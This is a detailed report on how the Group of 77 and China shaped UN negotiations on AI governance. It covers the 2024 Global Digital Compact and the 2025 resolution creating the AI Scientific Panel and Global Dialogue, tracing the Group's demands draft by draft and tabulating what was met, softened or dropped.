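# The Group of 77 and China in UN negotiations on AI governance

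## What is the Group of 77 and China, and how does it reach a common position?

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the coalition through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations. It negotiates on economic and development issues such as aid, debt, trade and climate finance, and by 2023 it was also taking positions on artificial intelligence (AI). AI became a serious subject of UN negotiations with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that member states adopted in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. In both negotiations, one speaker represented more than 130 governments, and what that speaker could say depended on what those governments had agreed among themselves.

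### Founding, members and China

The Group dates from 15 June 1964, when seventy-seven developing countries issued a joint declaration in Geneva at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). They held that the rules of trade and finance favoured countries that had already industrialised, and that they would bargain better as a bloc. In the sixtieth-anniversary declaration of the Group of 77 (2024), foreign ministers wrote that the imbalances behind the Group's creation, including those in technology, "persist to this day".

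The Group kept its name as its membership grew. The Rio Times, an English-language newspaper in Brazil, reported that it had 134 member countries in September 2023 and described China as a "guest" at the Group's summit in Havana that month. The Group's own list of members includes China, but the Chinese government says it supports the Group politically, and since the 1990s financially, without being a member. The name "the Group of 77 and China" is compatible with both accounts, and statements issued under it are also made on China's behalf.

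China also seems to have influenced the wording of the Group's texts. The Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) contains the phrases "win-win" cooperation and "a community of shared future for humankind", both common in Chinese diplomacy. Both phrases also appear in the Group's main summit and ministerial texts of the next two years. None of these documents records who proposed them, but they would be surprising if China were only a guest at the Group's meetings.

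One member state chairs the Group for a year, and the post rotates among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Cuba held it in 2023, Uganda in 2024, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The Chair's mission in New York convenes the members, speaks for them and signs their letters. In October 2025, Iraq's ambassador, Luqman Al Fayli, sent the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) to the Secretary-General for circulation as a UN document. The Group also has a secretariat, but it is short of money and staff. Heads of state and government meeting in Kampala asked the Chair to set up a working group on the shortage in the Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024).

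### How a UN text comes about

Most General Assembly negotiations, including those on AI, follow roughly the same course:

1. The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country. Sweden worked with Rwanda and later Zambia on the Compact, and Spain with Costa Rica on the 2025 AI resolution. For the 2026 consultations on the new AI dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) thanked co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia.
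2. The co-facilitators hold informal consultations and collect written contributions. Delegations try to influence the text before it exists. In December 2023 the Group of 77 (2023) reminded the co-facilitators of the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which states later annexed the Compact, of a letter it had sent in August. It promised written proposals, and it requested a meeting on a Compact issues paper on which states had not yet had a chance to comment.
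3. The co-facilitators write a first text, the zero draft. From then on delegations argue over amendments to it, so wording that gets in at this stage has a head start.
4. Delegations go through the draft in one or more readings and say what they would add, cut or change. The co-facilitators issue revised versions, numbered Rev1, Rev2 and so on.
5. When the co-facilitators think agreement is close, they put the text under a silence procedure: it counts as agreed unless a state or group objects before a deadline, often two or three days away. An objection "breaks silence" and usually reopens the talks.
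6. The General Assembly adopts the text, by consensus (that is, without a vote) or, if any state insists, by a vote in which each state has one.

With more than 130 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, the Group could pass any resolution, even one that needs a two-thirds majority. But it rarely has much to gain from outvoting other countries on technology, because Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and most of the money and know-how the Group wants is in countries outside it. If those countries voted against a text, they would be unlikely to provide the help it promised. The Group therefore makes concessions to reach consensus. When the Assembly adopted the AI resolution on 26 August 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) said it was "pleased to join consensus". It also warned other delegations not to mistake its flexibility for a readiness to give up its core priorities, the first of which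 is capacity building (help with skills, institutions, computing power and data).

### How the Group agrees with itself

The Group's members negotiate among themselves before and during the wider UN negotiations. The Chair cannot follow every subject, so it commonly assigns one to a lead country, whose diplomats draft the common position and collect comments from the other members. The members settle the text by consensus, with no option of a vote if they disagree, so a determined minority can keep a sentence out. The Chair or the lead country then presents the agreed text to the co-facilitators as the position of the whole Group.

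Kenya was the Group's lead country on AI in 2025. Iraq, as chair, delivered the Group's closing speech in August and thanked Kenya's delegation for representing the Group "throughout the eight-month negotiation process". This arrangement helps small missions that have no AI specialist, because another country's expert represents them in technical negotiations. It also gives one delegation a lot of responsibility, since it has to judge during the talks how far the other members will follow it.

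Consensus among so many governments takes time, and the co-facilitators' timetable does not always allow for it. In April 2024 they circulated the zero draft of the Compact and scheduled the first reading for the 12th. In a statement, the Group of 77, chaired by Uganda, asked them to postpone the reading so that delegations could consult their capitals and the Group could then coordinate its position on a draft it called detailed and technical. The statement also contained thirteen comments on the substance, and in four of them the Group explicitly reiterated a view. The Group can respond quickly when it already has a position, but new proposals are harder. On the draft's follow-up section, it mostly said that it would have to examine the proposals further.

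Members may also speak for themselves. They normally begin by aligning themselves with the Group's statement, and sometimes then record what the common text left out. Mariyam Midhfa Naeem, a joint secretary at the Maldivian foreign ministry, did so with unusual frankness two days before ministers adopted their declaration (Naeem, 2025, *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*). She regretted that the Group had not pushed for more ambitious language on debt, citing a World Bank count of 64 members, nearly half of the Group, at risk of debt distress in 2024. The Maldives had wanted more on debt relief for building resilience, on debt swaps and on the rules for sovereign debt. She said the Group had no position on the issue because members had not had enough time to discuss it. She also dissociated her country from two paragraphs on the Chagos Archipelago, the islands to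 its south, but still joined the consensus.

When members cannot agree on anything new about a subject, they often reprint the previous year's wording. The list of urgent actions in the 2025 ministerial declaration repeats, word for word, the 2024 items on debt swaps and sovereign debt architecture, though Naeem credited the declaration with technical updates elsewhere in its debt paragraphs. Reprinting can also preserve mistakes. The Group held its first ministerial meeting in Algiers in October 1967, but the Kampala document and the 2024 and 2025 declarations all place it in 1964. The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) corrected the date.

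When a paragraph recurs every year in the Group's texts on AI, it shows that no member objected to it, which is weaker evidence that members consider it a priority than it seems. A demand may be missing because no member cared about it, or because a few cared a great deal and others refused to accept it.

### From technology transfer to AI

The Group's demand for technology goes back to its first decade. In 1974, at the urging of developing countries, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order, whose principles included access to modern technology. Later in the 1970s governments began negotiating a code of conduct on technology transfer through UNCTAD. The Group wanted binding rules and the industrialised countries wanted voluntary guidelines, and the talks petered out in 1985 without a code. The Group was still making much the same argument in its April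 2024 statement, which objected that the drafters had qualified technology transfer with "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" more heavily than the UN's 2030 development agenda does, and called this unacceptable.

The demand extended to digital policy at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments there recognised the special funding needs of developing countries. They also affirmed that public policy for the internet is the sovereign right of states, while giving companies and civil society roles of their own. The Group wants roughly the same from any digital agreement, with development as the purpose and governments in the lead, and it has referred back to the WSIS texts ever since.

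The group's leaders met in Havana on 15 and 16 September 2023. In the Havana Declaration, they stated that the WSIS documents "shall lay down the guiding principles for digital cooperation". They rejected technological monopolies and objected to dominant states using information technology as a tool of "containment and suppression". They did not name any state, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China eleven months earlier, and Cuba, the host, had been under an American embargo for six decades. The leaders also wanted governments to consider an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

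The Havana declaration has 47 paragraphs but only half a sentence on AI. Paragraph 31 asks for affordable internet connections, then ends with a call for conditions "to ensure ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". *Havana declaration*, an early commentary from Digital Watch, the digital policy observatory of the training organisation Diplo, wrongly states that the text contains no reference to AI.

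It is odd that the leaders said so little about AI in Havana, because the Group had said much more four months earlier. On 25 May 2023, a Cuban diplomat delivered a full statement for the Group of 77 (2023) at a consultation on AI for the Compact. The Group suggested that the Compact could "explore the possibility" of "norms, principles and regulatory standards on the use of AI", with developing countries taking an effective part in the work. This was cautious wording that stopped short of asking for rules. The Group also wanted AI in information technology to take account of the WSIS principles, and it proposed the technology framework with preferential access in nearly the words that the leaders later used. The leaders therefore kept the old demand about access but dropped the new proposal about norms. The two texts do not show whether members disagreed about norms or thought them too specialised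 for a summit.

The Group's negotiating statements and its leaders' texts continued to differ. In December 2023 the Group called for the "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on international AI governance, and tied this to technology transfer on favourable terms. Six weeks later, in Kampala, the leaders left out this call. The only mention of AI in the 156 paragraphs of the Kampala document repeats the Havana clause unchanged.

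The ministerial declaration of September 2024 was the first to give AI its own paragraph. Ministers welcomed a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, which China had proposed and the Assembly had adopted that July. They encouraged developed countries in particular to provide more investment and long-term financial support. They also called for the meaningful participation of developing countries in AI governance, including "decision making and norm setting", with the UN at the centre. The Group had first raised participation and norms some sixteen months earlier. Other paragraphs listed AI among the open issues of digital cooperation, linked it to the fair governance of data, and counted freely usable AI models among the digital goods that help development. The text was already out of date on one point, because the ministers met on 27 September and "looked forward" to a Compact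 that member states had adopted five days before.

In their 2025 declaration, the ministers repeated the 2024 paragraph on AI and added to it. They welcomed the new scientific panel and the dialogue, encouraged efforts towards "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and asked UN development agencies to help countries put AI to use. They also warned that AI and other emerging technologies could widen inequality, reinforce "structural dependencies" and leave governments less room to make their own policy. This concern goes beyond access, because a country can obtain the technology and still end up dependent on its supplier. The ministers described the dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and the Group of 77 welcomed it in the same words when consultations opened in January 2026.

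## What did the Group gain and lose in the 2024 Global Digital Compact?

The Group's demands for the Compact went beyond its leaders' half sentence on AI in Havana and Kampala. Uganda, as Chair, set out these demands in two statements in February 2024, before any draft existed.

### What the Group asked for

On 12 February, Uganda's deputy ambassador, Godfrey Kwoba, complained for the Group of 77 that the co-facilitators' issues paper did not refer to technology transfer, although the Group had raised it repeatedly. On 29 February his colleague Marvin Ikondere delivered the comments of the Group of 77 on their outline of the Compact. Between them, the two diplomats asked for:

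- technology transfer throughout the Compact, on favourable terms, and a follow-up process to check whether technology, training and money were reaching developing countries
- the international technology framework, with preferential access, that the Group's leaders had proposed in Havana
- equal participation by all countries in decisions on AI governance, with the UN in a leading role
- international rules on data governance and data protection, which would also help data to cross borders for development and prevent monopolies
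- recognition of each state's sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use, in conformity with international law
- an end to technological monopoly and to unilateral coercive measures, the Group's term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one state or a few impose without UN authority.

The last of these was probably the hardest for Western governments to accept. Kwoba asked states to refrain from "any unilateral economic, financial or trade measures". He did not mention export controls, but the wording is broad enough to cover US limits on selling advanced chips to China, as well as the American embargo on Cuba and the sanctions on Iran and Syria. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its own position on digital governance, urged states to "stand against technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures". So the Group's demand also supported China in its dispute with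 the United States. Most members are not targets of sanctions or chip controls. They lost little by supporting the demand, and it is hard to know how many would have given up anything else to get it.

### Two resolutions on AI

In the February outline, the co-facilitators wrote only "placeholder pending ongoing discussions" under emerging technologies. One of those discussions was about a General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States had drafted. Ikondere asked why the section was empty. He insisted that the resolution should not pre-empt the Compact, and described the talks on it as "preliminary attempts" to start a discussion. The Group probably also had a tactical reason for this position. The sponsor of a resolution writes the text and decides which amendments to accept, whereas the Compact's co-facilitators, one of whom was from Zambia, a Group member, worked for all member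 states.

The Assembly adopted the American text, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and encourages help for developing countries. It also calls on states to avoid or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the campaign organisation Global Partners Digital asked for the Compact to name such systems, including social scoring and the use of biometrics to infer emotions, but none of the three revisions up to July did so.

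On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, China's text on capacity building, again without a vote. It calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, language China uses when it objects to American chip controls. The US text has more on safety and human rights, and the Chinese one has more on access. Because both passed by consensus, the Group's members never had to choose between them.

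The Group got what it wanted on pre-emption. The zero draft had a full chapter on AI and other emerging technologies, whose proposals the Group considered "a good basis". By May, in Rev1, the chapter provided for "the full and equal participation of all countries", a phrase from Kwoba's statement of 12 February. In Rev2 the co-facilitators changed "participation" to "representation" and added "especially developing countries". Every draft also contains the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Rev3 does not name either the American or the Chinese resolution. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) pointed this out, but mixed up which resolution was American and which was Chinese.

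Other parts of the AI chapter became weaker with each draft. The Group wanted a "leading" role for the UN, but the drafts called the role "vital" in Rev1, "critical" in Rev2 and "important" in Rev3, though Rev3 gave the UN a part in "shaping" governance as well as supporting it. Rev1 and Rev2 committed states to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". In Rev3 the co-facilitators replaced this with sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. They also replaced a planned AI fund, which was to start with $100 million, with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The commitments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI survived.

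### Three demands, draft by draft

**Technology transfer.** "On mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology, usually a company, decides whether to share it and at what price. The 2030 development agenda is more generous on environmental technology, calling for its transfer "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". The zero draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, mentioned technology transfer three times in its chapter on the digital economy. Two mentions had no conditions. The third referred to "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms", and the Group called such limits unacceptable.

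In Rev1, the text in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the co-facilitators deleted "voluntary" from that chapter but added "on mutually agreed terms" to the two mentions that had lacked it. The Group had objected to both qualifications, and the second now appeared in three places. On 16 May the Group nevertheless noted an effort to include several of its key points, and said it would have to look more closely at the draft.

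The 26 June draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Rev2, had a new sentence near the top stating that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". "Means of implementation" is UN language for money, technology and training. Two weeks later, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) no longer included the sentence. The co-facilitators had instead added a principle about partnerships to provide "the required means of implementation", including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The Group had wanted technology transfer to run through the whole Compact, and a cross-cutting principle partly achieves that. Surasky thought that the other cuts to financing reduced the principle to an expression of good wishes, which seems right, since it does not specify who must provide what.

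The term "unilateral measures" appears in none of the three revisions. After the zero draft, the G77 said only that it "would have appreciated more emphasis" on the obstacles developing countries face, including these measures. This was much milder than its language on technology transfer.

Two new commitments came closest to meeting the demand. In the same April statement the Group had asked for an "open, fair, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment" for digital development, and Rev1 added a commitment to foster one in almost those words. In Rev2 the co-facilitators narrowed its purpose to helping small and medium-sized businesses compete. In Rev3 they added a promise to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains of global digital products and services". China asks in its position paper for "an open, secure and stable supply chain of global digital products and services", so the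 promise very likely goes back to a Chinese proposal. But the promise leaves out "open" and adds "resilient", and a government that restricts chip exports could say it is making its supply chains more resilient.

**Data governance.** The Group had asked for international rules, and in Rev1 it came fairly close to getting a negotiation on them. Under Rev1, two co-facilitators would start talks in the Assembly's next session "towards a framework for international data governance", aiming for consensus by 2030 on principles and common standards. In Rev2 the "framework" became "arrangements", the 2030 target disappeared, and the talks could start as late as the 2026–27 session. Rev3 replaced the Assembly talks with a working group under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body based in Geneva. The group would hold a "multistakeholder dialogue" and could recommend arrangements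 to the Assembly. The chapter's title also changed, from "international data governance" in Rev1 to "data governance approaches" in Rev3.

This was a loss for the Group, because it has a majority in the Assembly and a working group can only recommend. The Group did make some smaller gains. Rev3 mentions "sharing the benefits of data", and data should now flow between countries "to mutual benefit", which resembles the Group's April request for flows that are "mutually beneficial". The South Centre, a policy institute run jointly by developing countries, was still uneasy in August. In its *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024), it argued that countries must keep their ability to regulate data leaving their territory, and it wanted to delete a reference to intellectual property that had entered the data chapter in Rev2.

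### Who broke the silence, and over what

The co-facilitators put Rev3 under a silence procedure on Friday 12 July, with a deadline the following Tuesday afternoon. By Surasky's account, the European Union, the Group, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and others broke the silence. He lists the main disputes as internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact. He does not say who objected to which, and he learned of the disputes only indirectly, so his account is not enough to credit the Group with any particular change that followed. He also heard of clashes inside the Group. His list does not include technology transfer or data, although Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) names cross-border data flows among the issues on which states clashed.

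Rev4 came out in late August, with a deadline of 29 August. This time the objections came from individual governments. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet policy specialist, wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that Russia and members of the Group, including India, Eritrea and Iran, had broken silence. They mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, counted more than ten states that broke silence during the talks. Neither account lists the Group as a whole among those that rejected Rev4.

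The difference matters because the Group had not asked for weaker human rights language. In February, Ikondere had wanted digital cooperation to serve "the protection and promotion of human rights, including the right to development". The objections to the wording on shutdowns are closer to a Group position, since Kwoba had claimed that every state has the right to govern the digital sphere within its jurisdiction. But he had added "in conformity with international law", and a common position on sovereignty does not show that over 130 governments wanted to defend shutdowns.

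The last attempt to change the text came on 22 September, at the opening of the summit that was to adopt it. Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the parent document, saying that the UN "shall not intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of states. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria sponsored it, and all but Belarus belong to the Group. The Republic of the Congo, also a member, proposed a motion to take no action, which would prevent a vote on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. More than 80 of the votes in favour must have come from Group members, even if every state outside the Group supported the motion. Sudan joined Russia and the sponsors in voting against. China abstained, as did Cuba and Iraq, the Group's chairs in 2023 and 2025.

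The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. According to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. China's foreign ministry welcomed it the next day.

### Closed talks and the case for a UN process

Companies, engineers and campaigners who work on internet policy are used to meetings that anyone can attend, but from July the Compact talks were closed. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, campaigners complained that Rev3, unlike earlier revisions, was not public. Rev4 reached these groups as a leak, which Alexander (2024) posted to a mailing list the day before the deadline. The co-facilitators did hold an open consultation on 22 August, but DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) describes it as a series of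 two-minute statements with little debate.

DNSRF's larger complaint was that governments can rewrite internet policy behind closed doors even when everyone else involved agrees on it. Its best example was the clause on shutdowns, which in Rev3 required any restriction on internet access to meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination, but in Rev4 required only that it be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law".

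The Group said the Compact should be "a Member State driven process throughout". Kwoba thanked the co-facilitators for consulting others and accepted a "multistakeholder approach" to the internet, with each participant in its own role. But he also wanted the UN to support internet governance, and poorer states to get help to take part in it on equal terms. At the UN, a small state has a seat and a vote whatever its budget, while open meetings favour those who can afford to send experts, and the largest technology companies come from a handful of countries.

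This argument seems stronger for AI than for the internet. The internet already had forums open to participants from any country, whereas many of the early AI initiatives had restricted membership. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries, mostly developing ones, that belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives. Still, giving every government a seat does not justify secrecy, which kept out some of the Group's natural allies. *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024), by the Indian non-profit IT for Change, criticised the draft for its silence on development finance and its "status-quoist vision of data governance", two points the Group could have made itself.

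On internet governance, the multistakeholder side kept most of what it wanted. Writing for ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, Markovski (2024) welcomed the final wording that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature" (*Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process*). Perhaps in exchange, Rev4 brought back "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from the WSIS texts that DNSRF feared could justify new intergovernmental bodies.

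### The tally

Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, gave the Group of 77's assessment of the Pact on the day it was adopted. She regretted, in a passage about climate change, that it fell short on money and technology. The agreements she listed included an "Annual Global Dialogue" on AI and "an inclusive process towards international data governance arrangements", both phrases that follow Rev2. The adopted Compact, in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), does not require the dialogue to be annual, and it keeps Rev3's working group on data. She did not mention unilateral measures or preferential access.

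| What the Group asked for | What the adopted Compact contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered in the Compact, with all countries taking part | A chapter on AI; "full and equal representation of all countries" | Met |
| A leading UN role in AI governance | An "important role" | Softened |
| Technology transfer throughout, on favourable terms | A general principle, "on mutually agreed terms" | Softened |
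| International data rules | A working group that may recommend "arrangements" | Softened |
| Each state's right to set its own internet rules | Respect for "national policies and priorities" | Softened |
| An end to technological monopoly | "Tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" | Softened |
| An end to unilateral coercive measures | No mention; a promise on stable supply chains | Dropped |
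| A technology framework with preferential access | No mention | Dropped |

The evidence for the Group's influence is strongest where the Group used the wording first. It used "full and equal participation of all countries" before any draft existed, and "non-discriminatory environment" entered the text a month after the Group asked for one. The sentence on market power was also new in Rev1, but others also worried about monopolies, and the Group's own word for them never entered the text.

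## How far did the Group shape the UN's AI panel and dialogue?

The Compact committed states to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). It did not settle who would choose the Panel's experts or what the Dialogue would produce. States negotiated those details in New York from January to August 2025, with Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain as co-facilitators.

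### The Group's design

At the first meeting, on 17 January, the Group of 77 said little about structure, except that the Dialogue needed "a strong intergovernmental foundation". By 19 February it had a full design. Its model for the Panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments set the rules and approve the summaries while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The Group of 77 proposed:

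- a plenary of government representatives
- a bureau, or leadership, elected by member states with a fair regional spread
- working groups of independent experts, who could also commission studies where research on developing countries was missing
- a Dialogue with two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation and standards, the other for companies, academics and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions
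- policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks" as the Dialogue's results.

The co-facilitators suggested a looser arrangement in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. The panel would have independent experts, with an open call for nominations overseen by a selection committee. The Dialogue would have "connected" tracks and non-binding outputs, and might combine existing meetings.

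On 14 March the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected both the selection committee and the idea of combining meetings, and did not want the tracks connected. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes at the Panel, full transparency about funding, and no high-level review of either body. If the Dialogue met only once a year, the Group wanted it to stay in one place, because moving each year could make it harder for developing countries to take part. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) later made nearly the opposite point, that meeting only in Geneva and New York creates travel and visa barriers.

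### Two committees, then a plenary

The zero draft came out five days later, without a selection committee but also without the Group's plenary. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to choose the research areas and oversee every report, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to the reports. The 40 seats would be split equally among the UN's five regional groups, so Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, where nearly all of the Group's members are, would have had 24. Developing countries would therefore have had a majority on the Advisory Committee, but the Expert Committee would have decided what the Panel wrote.

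The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, also objected to the draft, but for other reasons (ICC 2025). It disliked the description of the Dialogue as "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder" because this might suggest two separate tracks, and preferred the Compact's wording, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". It also wanted the text to rule out new research by the Panel. The Group wanted the opposite on both points, and the adopted resolution is much closer to the ICC's comments.

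Rev1, of 15 May, came closer to the Group's design than any other draft. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it had a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly. The plenary, which the Group had wanted, would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work, give it input, and decide when and where the Dialogue met. But the co-facilitators had also brought back a committee to choose the experts, a version of the one the Group had rejected. States would nominate ten of the committee's members for the plenary to elect, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten.

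### Rev2 and the Group's refusal

On 4 June the co-facilitators removed both. Under Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint. The experts would elect their own chairs, and the Assembly would hear from the Panel once a year. The Dialogue would be a single multistakeholder plenary meeting with a high-level segment for governments.

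The negotiations also weakened the provisions on capacity building, the Group's first priority. Under the zero draft, the Panel would have identified gaps in capacity building, and under Rev1, the Dialogue would have shared information on existing programmes. On this subject, Rev2 contained only the words "capacity gaps" in a list of topics and a request for donors to pay for travel.

In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) planned one more consultation, on 11 June, and a silence procedure soon after. But the Group was "not in a position to support" the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June. The Group wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies, laws and regulations.

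Global Partners Digital also disliked Rev2, but because it thought the draft gave states too much control. It had welcomed the appointment committee in Rev1, and it argued that "a purely state-led selection process undermines inclusive, transparent and balanced governance". That overstates states' role in Rev2, since the Secretary-General would draw up the list and states could only accept or refuse it. But the objection applies to the Group's own design, in which member states would have elected the Panel's leaders.

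Others objected out of concern for the Panel's independence. Iran had said in August that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, warned that such positions undermine the Panel's intended independence. Governments that choose the experts can pick people who will protect their interests.

The Group argued that a panel needs "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility, and so needs defined roles for both states and scientists. Tony Oweke, the Kenyan diplomat who negotiated for the Group, has since developed this argument in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policy. He also acknowledged the drawbacks of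 using the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as a model. Its assessments take six to seven years, and governments find the summaries increasingly hard to approve.

That is a serious problem for the Group's design, because the Group also wanted annual reports and quarterly digests. It never said whether its plenary would have to approve them. If the plenary had to do so line by line, as IPCC governments do, producing a digest every quarter seems close to impossible. The legitimacy argument better supports letting governments suggest questions, which would make them more likely to read the answers, than letting them elect the people who lead the work.

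### Rev3, Rev4 and the resolution

Rev3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* followed on 24 June, a week after Global Partners Digital reported the Group's refusal. The co-facilitators expanded "capacity gaps" into a clause on AI capacity building, access to AI applications, and skills in high-performance computing. A new paragraph gave UN agencies a role in capacity building, including "tailored assistance". The Panel would have "balanced geographic representation", with no more than two members of any nationality, and could hold exchanges with the Assembly twice a year. Donors' contributions would be public. The Dialogue would alternate between Geneva and New York, and its topics would now include open-source software, open data and open AI models.

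The timing is the best circumstantial evidence that the Group's refusal had an effect. The co-facilitators needed the Group's support, and the largest additions were on the subject it cared about most. But they did not have to make a new concession to satisfy it, because the clause on capacity, including its limitation to "existing" mechanisms, closely follows a commitment that every government had already accepted in the Compact. The evidence of the Group's influence is weaker for open models, which it had not mentioned in its January, February and March statements.

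On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put Rev4 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* under silence, giving delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object. They had deleted wording from earlier drafts that gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The Secretary-General would instead take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". The limit of two members no longer applied to nationality, only to affiliation, meaning employer or institution.

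They had also rewritten the paragraph on UN agencies. In Rev3 the Assembly decided that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" with the agencies to capacity building. In Rev4 it stressed that their work "will contribute" and encouraged the agencies to take that work into consideration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) calls this a strengthening. It looks more like a weakening, since agencies can consider the work without acting on it.

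The text changed again before the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325 on 26 August, without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restores "due consideration to nominations from Member States" alongside the new wording on developing countries, and applies the limit of two to both nationality and affiliation. Somebody probably objected to Rev4, but neither CADE's account nor Oweke's identifies who. The Group is an obvious candidate, because it told the Assembly that it had emphasised "meaningful participation in nomination processes", but Iran and others could have insisted on the same words for themselves.

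### From a declaration to "common understandings"

The clause on what the Dialogue should produce changed in every version:

- **Zero draft, 19 March:** a summary by the two co-chairs.
- **Rev1, 15 May:** a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt, with consultations before each Dialogue held in New York.
- **Rev2, 4 June:** "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review of the Compact, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.
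- **Rev3, 24 June:** a separate resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before that review.
- **Rev4, 17 July:** a declaration, negotiated by governments, that companies and civil society could also endorse, as an input to the review.
- **Resolution 79/325, 26 August:** "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas", also as an input to the review.

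The Group had the most to gain from Rev3 because it has a majority in the Assembly. UN agencies act on the Assembly's resolutions, and later texts build on them. The chapter in Rev2 would have been part of a much larger bargain over the whole Compact. The final wording does not specify a type of document or require anyone to adopt one.

Opposition to a negotiated text came from several sources. The ICC wanted the Dialogue to exchange best practices without "negotiations over wording of text", and Global Partners Digital wanted it to avoid outcomes negotiated purely by states. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes the resolution proposed in Rev3 as "a contentious point" among governments, but does not specify for which ones. Once the second Dialogue's co-chairs are in place for 2027, governments will hold the consultations, which are supposed to produce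 some agreement. This gives the Group more than the co-chairs' summary in the zero draft, but much less than the "shared governance frameworks" it had wanted.

### Demand and result

| What the Group asked for | What resolution 79/325 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives | Up to two exchanges a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs | Dropped |
| A bureau elected by member states | Co-chairs and vice-chairs elected by the Panel itself | Dropped |
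| No selection committee | An open call, a list from the Secretary-General, appointment by the Assembly | Met |
| Geographical balance at all levels | "Balanced geographic representation"; one co-chair from a developing country | Met |
| Power to commission new studies | Assessments of "existing research" | Dropped |
| Fellowships or training at the Panel | No mention | Dropped |
| Capacity building | A topic for the Dialogue; encouragement to UN agencies | Softened |
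| Separate tracks for governments and others | A multistakeholder plenary with a governmental segment | Dropped |
| A fixed place for the Dialogue | Alternation between Geneva and New York | Softened |
| Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | "Common understandings" | Softened |
| Transparent funding | Voluntary contributions made public | Met |
| No high-level review | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation during the Compact's review | Softened |

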